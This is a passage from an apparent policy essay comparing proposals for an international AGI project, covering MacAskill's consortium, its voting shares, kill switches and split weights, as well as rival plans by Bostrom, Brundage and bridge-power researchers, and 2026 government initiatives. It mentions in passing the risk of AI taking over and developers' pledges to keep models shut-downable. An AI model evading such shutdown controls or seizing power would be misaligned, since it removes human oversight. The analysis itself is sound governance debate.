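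MacAskill admits that such threats look far-fetched today, though they would become plausible if governments expected an intelligence explosion and feared losing all their power to whoever went first. He thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as something like electricity or the internet, in which case sharing costs would be the main attraction and the project would be less likely. He has also become more hesitant about the idea since first drafting it, partly because he now gives more weight to the possibility of a fairly muted intelligence explosion.

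### Restricting AI research instead of all large models

A ban on every large training run outside the project would also stop useful work. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill proposes a narrower monopoly. A training run would be reserved for the project only if it exceeded the compute limit and was meant to produce dangerous abilities, chiefly automating AI research or chip design, but also making things like engineered pathogens. He focuses on AI research because an intelligence explosion would begin there and leave people little time to deal with everything else.

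He would encourage other abilities, including forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation and finding deals that benefit both sides. He calls these "artificial wisdom". Governments could pay for them with grants and prizes, or by promising in advance to buy systems that pass certain tests. Companies would keep profitable work, and countries outside the project would have less reason to build a rival.

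MacAskill describes two ways to write the rule. The law could require companies to get permission for every run above the limit, which is more restrictive, or prohibit only the dangerous result, which is riskier. He thinks either is enforceable because only a few companies could afford such runs. Inspectors could test a model periodically during training or work inside the company, and offenders could face prison. He compares this to fraud, which is illegal even though no statute describes every form of it.

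The comparison with fraud is less reassuring than it seems, because the prohibited skill is hard to separate from a legitimate product. A company can easily do business without committing fraud, but companies want to sell AI that programs well, and much of AI research is programming. A model trained to write ordinary software would therefore learn much of the prohibited skill. MacAskill acknowledges the related danger that someone could train a permitted model further into a prohibited one, and he is unsure whether the plan is technically feasible. His draft treaty is more cautious and requires permission and oversight for every large training run.

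### Counting the votes

The United States could make ordinary decisions alone, but major ones would need two thirds of the vote. Major decisions include the AI's values, the release of its weights, which company to hire, when to deploy a model, and any amendment of the treaty. Whether the United States could reach two thirds alone would depend on who bought the 23%, because equity held by companies and individuals would carry no votes.

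If companies buy all 23%, the 10% reserve votes, and officials count only voting equity, the United States holds 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%. That is just over two thirds, so it could pass a major decision against everyone else. The same would be true on the first day, before anyone had bought any of the 23%.

| Who owns the 23% | Reserve votes | Reserve does not vote |
|---|---|---|
| Only states | US has 52.0% | US has 57.8% |
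| Only companies and individuals | US has 67.5% | US has 77.6% |

The 67.5% result is fragile, because the United States would need the support of at least one other voter if states bought slightly more than one of the 23 points. If the reserve carried no votes, states would have to buy more than 11 points to have the same effect. The draft treaty suggests that the reserve has no votes, since it lists influence over decisions among the extra benefits that only members receive. The draft also leaves open whether the threshold is two thirds of all equity, including non-voting shares, in which case the United States would always need almost 15 more points.

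MacAskill's main proposal has a second condition that makes these sums matter much less. Two thirds of the founders (six of the nine) must also agree, and each has one vote, so New Zealand counts as much as the United States. The United States would need the support of five of the other eight founders, and only four of those are Five Eyes members. This is a stricter check than in 1964, when the United States needed less than a third of the other members' votes.

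But the draft treaty's voting rule omits the founders' condition. An American government with 67.5% of the vote could therefore rewrite the treaty alone, or decide which countries were in good standing. The omission is probably an oversight, because MacAskill presents the draft as a fuller version of the same proposal, but the other founders should still care about the voting rule more than any other clause.

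Even with that clause restored, the other members could not vote to punish the United States, because enforcement is a major decision and together they would hold at most 48% of the vote in the cases above. Forethought's informal review of voting rules finds that weighted votes make powerful states more willing to join, but are associated with lower compliance and a greater risk that strong members exploit weak ones. Equal votes can deter powerful states from joining. The United States stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, after other countries refused to weight the votes.

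### Whether shared switches could bind the host

Since votes cannot restrain the United States, MacAskill adds physical safeguards. He is particularly concerned that the United States might seize the project's data centres once they contain AGI. Half of the data centres would be on American soil and the rest in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would take six founders acting together. The draft treaty does not include the kill switches or the split weights.

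MacAskill suggests splitting the weights with a method such as Shamir's secret sharing. This method can divide a secret number among nine founders so that any six can recover it. A computer picks a random degree-five polynomial whose value at zero is the secret, and gives each founder one point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and therefore the secret, while five leave every possible secret equally likely. In practice, the founders would probably split a short decryption key this way and leave the enormous weights file in one piece.

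The encryption is mathematically sound, but it protects a model only in storage. A computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model or train it further, and an AGI worth seizing would be running most of the time, often in American data centers. Chips that keep their memory encrypted would make theft harder, but the host would still have the hardware, the engineers and unlimited time to try to extract the weights.

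The host can disable a simple kill switch by cutting the cable. It would be better to build chips that stop working unless the founders renew their permission every few days. Seizing the building would not be enough to keep such chips running, although American companies design most AI chips and might know how to remove the lock. MacAskill also leaves open how many founders must agree to a shutdown. If one is enough, any of the nine governments could halt the project, and so could a hacker who broke into one of them. If six must agree, the United States could block a shutdown with the support of three other founders.

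MacAskill thinks the United States plausibly would not accept shared switches. As a milder alternative, each founder could own some of the chips and destroy its own if others broke the agreement. A foreign owner would have difficulty reaching chips inside the United States during a seizure. Destroying the chips abroad would slow the Americans somewhat but leave the allies with nothing.

The allies could also stop supplying chipmaking machines, but chips already installed would keep working for years. How much any of this deters the United States depends on how fast AGI turns into overwhelming power. Washington would badly miss the allies' data centres and new chips if that takes several years, but might not need them if it takes a few months. Forethought's report listed as an open question whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member with a decisive advantage, and the switches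 do not settle it. They might still make a seizure harder to hide, since Americans would have to break the locks in front of colleagues from other countries. That would give the allies some warning and the engineers a clear moment to refuse.

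## Objections and rival plans

Kill switches and split weights matter only if the United States joins the consortium. Many critics doubt that it would, or that its companies would agree, and several rival plans require less of both.

### Would the leaders agree?

People use the label "CERN for AI" for very different things: a public counterweight to the companies, an institute that tests models, a way to buy computers for European researchers, or a joint builder of frontier models. Some campaigners for "red lines", meaning binding international bans on specified dangerous uses or abilities of AI, call the whole idea a distraction. They argue that governments might fund a new public laboratory, but that it would probably trail the companies by two or three generations and make nobody safer. In their view, a consortium would help only if the leading companies paused and merged, which would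 be much harder than setting up a new institution because even Mistral, a French company well behind the leaders, would resist being absorbed.

These campaigners want the bans first and an inspectorate like the IAEA next. They point out that the ozone treaties began with a general convention and added detailed controls later, and that the EU passed its AI Act before it had an enforcement office or had settled every technical threshold. They assume that AI safety mainly lacks enforcement and political will, rather than research. Anyone who thinks nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI safe has more reason to want a joint laboratory.

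A global call for red lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, proposes a list of prohibitions, auditable verification, and an independent body to oversee both. As Gizmodo pointed out, it leaves the hard part, the details, to governments. Such a treaty is still easier to negotiate than a consortium, because nobody has to agree on shares, votes or staff. But a red line strict enough to prevent an intelligence explosion would require the leading companies to give up a great deal. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. Banning that would meet much the same resistance as MAGIC, and a milder ban would allow the race to continue.

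Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thinks the biggest obstacle is that nobody has written a detailed plan that fits the interests of companies and countries. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he sketches a plan with four steps. Members would first build very secure chips and data centres, then pool their safety research and agree on how to proceed. After that, they would scale AI well beyond human intelligence, and finally distribute weaker versions around the world.

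Brundage's answer to the problem of merging rivals is to do it gradually. One company might commit 1% of its computing power, a second would match it, the first would go to 3%, and so on. Members could also sign contracts that take effect only once enough others have signed, so that nobody takes a large risk alone. This would make it much easier to start, but a company that has pooled 3% of its computing power can still race with the other 97%. Each company would eventually have to give up its lead, and gradual steps only postpone that decision. Brundage also leaves open how members would sell what they built together, which is probably one of the first things a company would ask.

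MacAskill's design has since supplied much of the missing detail, including shares, votes and a draft treaty. None of the main government initiatives of 2026 took it up. This is some evidence that a lack of detail was not the main obstacle, though one year is a short time to judge by.

MacAskill doesn't expect governments to act on the plan soon. In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, the forum copy of his proposal, MacAskill (2026) argues that designs should be ready in case an event suddenly changes political sentiment and leaders move quickly. This is a good reason to put a little effort into drafting, even if the chance of such an event is low. But the same argument applies equally to a red-lines treaty, and in a crisis governments could agree on a halt to training large models more quickly than they could staff a laboratory. Governments could also adopt one plan after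 the other, since MAGIC would need a ban anyway.

### Could a treaty body be fast and competent enough?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that an international organisation could keep up with AI development. He thinks many such bodies are slow and that a treaty to create a new one might take years. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes leaving development to companies while letting people and governments worldwide buy shares in them. The host country, presumably the United States, would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. Other governments would have influence as shareholders and through their own laws on AI products.

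The model works with one AGI company or several, and Bostrom takes no position on which is better. With one, the host government might subsidise the chosen company and restrict its rivals' access to chips, and the company could buy up competitors. Rival powers such as China would be welcome to invest, perhaps up to 20% per country. The present industry is fairly close to the version with several companies, so governments could start at once and add treaties later, which is a large part of the appeal.

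Bostrom also argues that his model is fairer than it looks. He compares it with a nationalised American project using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. If every American had an equal stake in the national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96 (1 − 0.042), because Americans are 4.2% of the world's population. For worldwide share ownership he estimates 0.90 to 0.92, because the figure for all wealth is about 0.89 and shares are more concentrated than other wealth. On this measure, ownership by the world's investors is slightly less unequal than ownership by the American public.

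This comparison leaves out a multinational consortium. The citizens of MacAskill's nine founding countries are about 9% of the world's people, so the same formula gives about 0.91 if they all had equal stakes. Giving the United States 52 of the founders' 67 points, as he proposes, raises the figure to about 0.94. Paying out the 10% reserve to the rest of the world would probably lower it to below 0.9 if every country qualified. The consortium and the stock market therefore have nearly equal scores, and the result depends more on the reserve than on the number of founding countries.

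The coefficient is also a poor measure of control. Bostrom suggests, purely as an illustration, that some shares might carry one vote each and others a thousand. If 1% of the shares carried a thousand votes each, they would account for 91% of all votes.

Private ownership would not remove the need for fast, competent officials either. Bostrom expects ordinary regulation to fall behind if AI improves very quickly, so he recommends unusually close ties between the company and the government, perhaps with officials working inside the company. He also concedes that an AGI company might be easier to nationalise than a defence contractor, because it would make huge profits and create few jobs. His main safeguard against nationalisation is that rich and powerful shareholders, at home and abroad, would oppose it. Their opposition might deter a government that wants the money, but probably not one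 that fears losing control of a decisive weapon.

Some critics add that open investment would reward the founders and early investors of AI companies for making the world more dangerous. Bostrom has replied that current law does not tax people for raising such risks, and that it might be bad to punish them afterwards for following the incentives they had.

The best reply is that a treaty body can leave the engineering to companies. Intelsat did this and had a satellite in orbit within a year, and MacAskill's project would also hire companies. Brundage admits that the collaboration he proposes could turn into a huge, ineffective bureaucracy. He would leave private companies the work they do better, and plan in advance how to wind the project down if it failed. He also worries that a member with its own secret project might vote to slow the shared one, and suggests letting randomly chosen people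 make some decisions.

Speed is less of an advantage if the aim is to slow down at dangerous moments, though only a consortium with a big lead or a monopoly could do that without being overtaken. MacAskill expects most of the benefit of an international project to come from its monopoly and from stopping the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. He lists bureaucracy as a drawback compared with a purely American project, because it could let competitors catch up or lead to mistakes that allow AI to take over. He has also come to think it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment, which would remove one of the main reasons to replace AI companies.

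### Leaks and China

A joint laboratory might employ people from dozens of countries, some perhaps with diplomatic protection. Bostrom asks how it could keep them from passing on code or models before the models were safe. He thinks security would be daunting even among allies.

Defenders answer that the consortium can be small, and that members could vote and use its services without access to the model weights. Inclusion might even reduce the spread of dangerous technology, since a country with a stake in the shared project has less reason to build and release its own model.

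For this reason, Brundage's plan starts with security. When he wrote it, the only secure AI data centres were small, and the protected parts of chips could not hold a full-sized model. He wants governments to press chipmakers for better protection, and he wants the project's own red teams to test it regularly. He would also divide the research secrets among separate teams, so that one leaker could reveal only part of them.

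These measures would protect weights better than ideas, because a scientist who goes home will still remember a training method. They also conflict with one of the main arguments for including several governments, that foreign members could expose abuse. To find a hidden loyalty in a model, a member's engineers would need deep access to the model and how it was trained, and that access would also let them leak the model. Brundage acknowledges that dividing up the secrets might go too far and make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project.

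Leaving China out makes the leaks easier to manage, but it could provoke a race. MacAskill counts this risk as a disadvantage of his plan compared with a global project under the United Nations. He still prefers his own plan because a UN project would be less feasible, would make more concessions to authoritarian countries, and could be deadlocked in the Security Council. China could buy in later, but even if it bought all of the shares on sale, the nine founders would keep 67% of the equity, just enough for the two-thirds vote on major decisions. China would get a good share of the profits but would be unable to block decisions, which is unlikely to reassure a government that fears American domination.

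Brundage thinks the question of China's participation must be addressed soon. He hopes that an open, well-run first step would allow both the United States and China to take part. If China stayed out, he expects the collaboration would keep its lead because it would absorb ideas from all over the world and release only some of them, while China would have a narrower pool of talent and any ideas it could steal. He is less sure about chips, where he thinks the Western lead is already shrinking.

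His argument addresses the fear that China would overtake the project, but not the fear that the project would provoke China. The larger the consortium's lead, the more China could gain from theft or sabotage. Excluding China does little harm if China is going to race regardless, but it could do great harm if, as Rendall and colleagues think, China has not yet started racing.

### A laboratory for the bridge powers

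Other countries could also build AGI without the United States or China. In November 2025, 29 researchers and policy experts, including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, proposed a partnership of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with substantial AI resources, in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025). They estimate that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. They argue that other countries are therefore vulnerable whether or not they rely on foreign models. Suppliers can cut them off, raise prices or copy their data, but countries that avoid foreign models may fall behind economically and militarily.

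Their case that the partnership is feasible starts with the cost of training a model, which is the same however many people use it. Several countries can therefore share an expense that none could afford alone. They project the following costs for the leading developers.

| Year | Most expensive training run | Most expensive computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
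| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

Europe has already committed more than €20 billion to AI infrastructure. Its plans include five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 advanced chips each by 2027, or at least 500,000 in total. By comparison, in October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s and the other G7 countries together had 79,000.

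These projections may be much too low. They assume that training costs grow by a factor of 2.4 each year, reaching about $38 billion in 2030. MacAskill forecasts $1 trillion, more than 25 times as much. A group of rich countries could pay $38 billion without much trouble, but $1 trillion would seriously strain their budgets. Abecassis and colleagues warn that their figures are uncertain, and note that the head of Anthropic had predicted training runs costing $5–10 billion by 2026.

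The partnership would also need researchers. The Blueprint reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This count includes anyone born in a bridge power who has since settled in California, so it measures how many might be persuaded to return but is little guide to how many would. Abecassis and colleagues hope to attract researchers with good salaries, enough computing power and a commitment to responsible development. Chips would be harder to get, since in practice the partnership would have to buy them from American companies.

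Proponents concede that bridge powers cannot match American or Chinese spending in the short term, but argue that they don't need to. DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to the leading models for less money, and a public partnership could concentrate on reliability, which banks, hospitals and governments want. Proponents also argue that the partnership "need not dominate the frontier" to be useful. A model slightly behind the best would still give its owners a guaranteed supply of AI and a stronger position in negotiations. Even if the project fell short of that, the members would keep the data centres and trained staff.

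This is a reasonable case for an insurance policy, but a laboratory that leaves its rivals free to continue cannot end a race. American and Chinese developers would still have the same reasons to hurry, and they would have one more competitor. Like MAGIC without its ban, the new laboratory would have to keep up with them. In the urn analogy, the world would draw once more. Bostrom makes the same point about any "CERN" or "Intelsat" for AGI that comes without a ban. The original Intelsat did not prevent the Soviet Union and its allies from setting up a rival system, Intersputnik.

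A bridge-power laboratory might still help bring about a consortium that includes the leaders. The allies' threat to start an "Airbus for AGI" would be far more credible if they already had a working laboratory. They could then contribute its computers and researchers to the joint project, if they were willing to give up the independence they had built it for.

### What governments did in 2026

Governments discussed international bodies for AI throughout 2026, but none of the initiatives below creates a joint developer.

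China founded the only new intergovernmental organisation among the rival plans. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as an independent body, based in Shanghai, that will promote cooperation and the safe and fair development of AI. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed in July, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam followed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI, and does not include training models.

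In September a mostly different group of leaders called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) was signed by 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing. Four of the nine countries MacAskill names as founders signed: Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands. The proposed institution resembles the IAEA-like half of MAGIC, without the laboratory, and is close to what the red-lines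 campaigners want next, although the call is not binding.

OpenAI has also backed an international body, but one that would leave the companies in business. In May its head of global affairs said the company would support a global governance body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly proposed an international forum at a G7 summit in France. SiliconANGLE (2026) called enforcement the open question, because outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data centre. In its more specific September text, OpenAI asks for compatible national and international standards, common measurements and incident reporting, again led by the United States.

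That text came after talks between the United States and China, Curi (2026) reported in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*. Axios wrote in the same month that Washington had announced a regular dialogue with Beijing on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *The AI arms race has a new front*, by Catherine Thorbecke, reports that when the two presidents met again in November, Donald Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. The incident channel could build some of the trust a joint project would need, but it commits neither country to share a model or stop training one.

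The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), signed in Paris on 9 November, commits nine governments and nine companies to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, clearer responsibility for harm and faster warnings about incidents. The developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, also promised that each would maintain ways of shutting down the models it controls, even during training. Britain, France and Japan had joined by that date, but the United States and China, which have about 90% of the world's AI computing power by the Blueprint's estimate, signed neither this declaration nor the September call.
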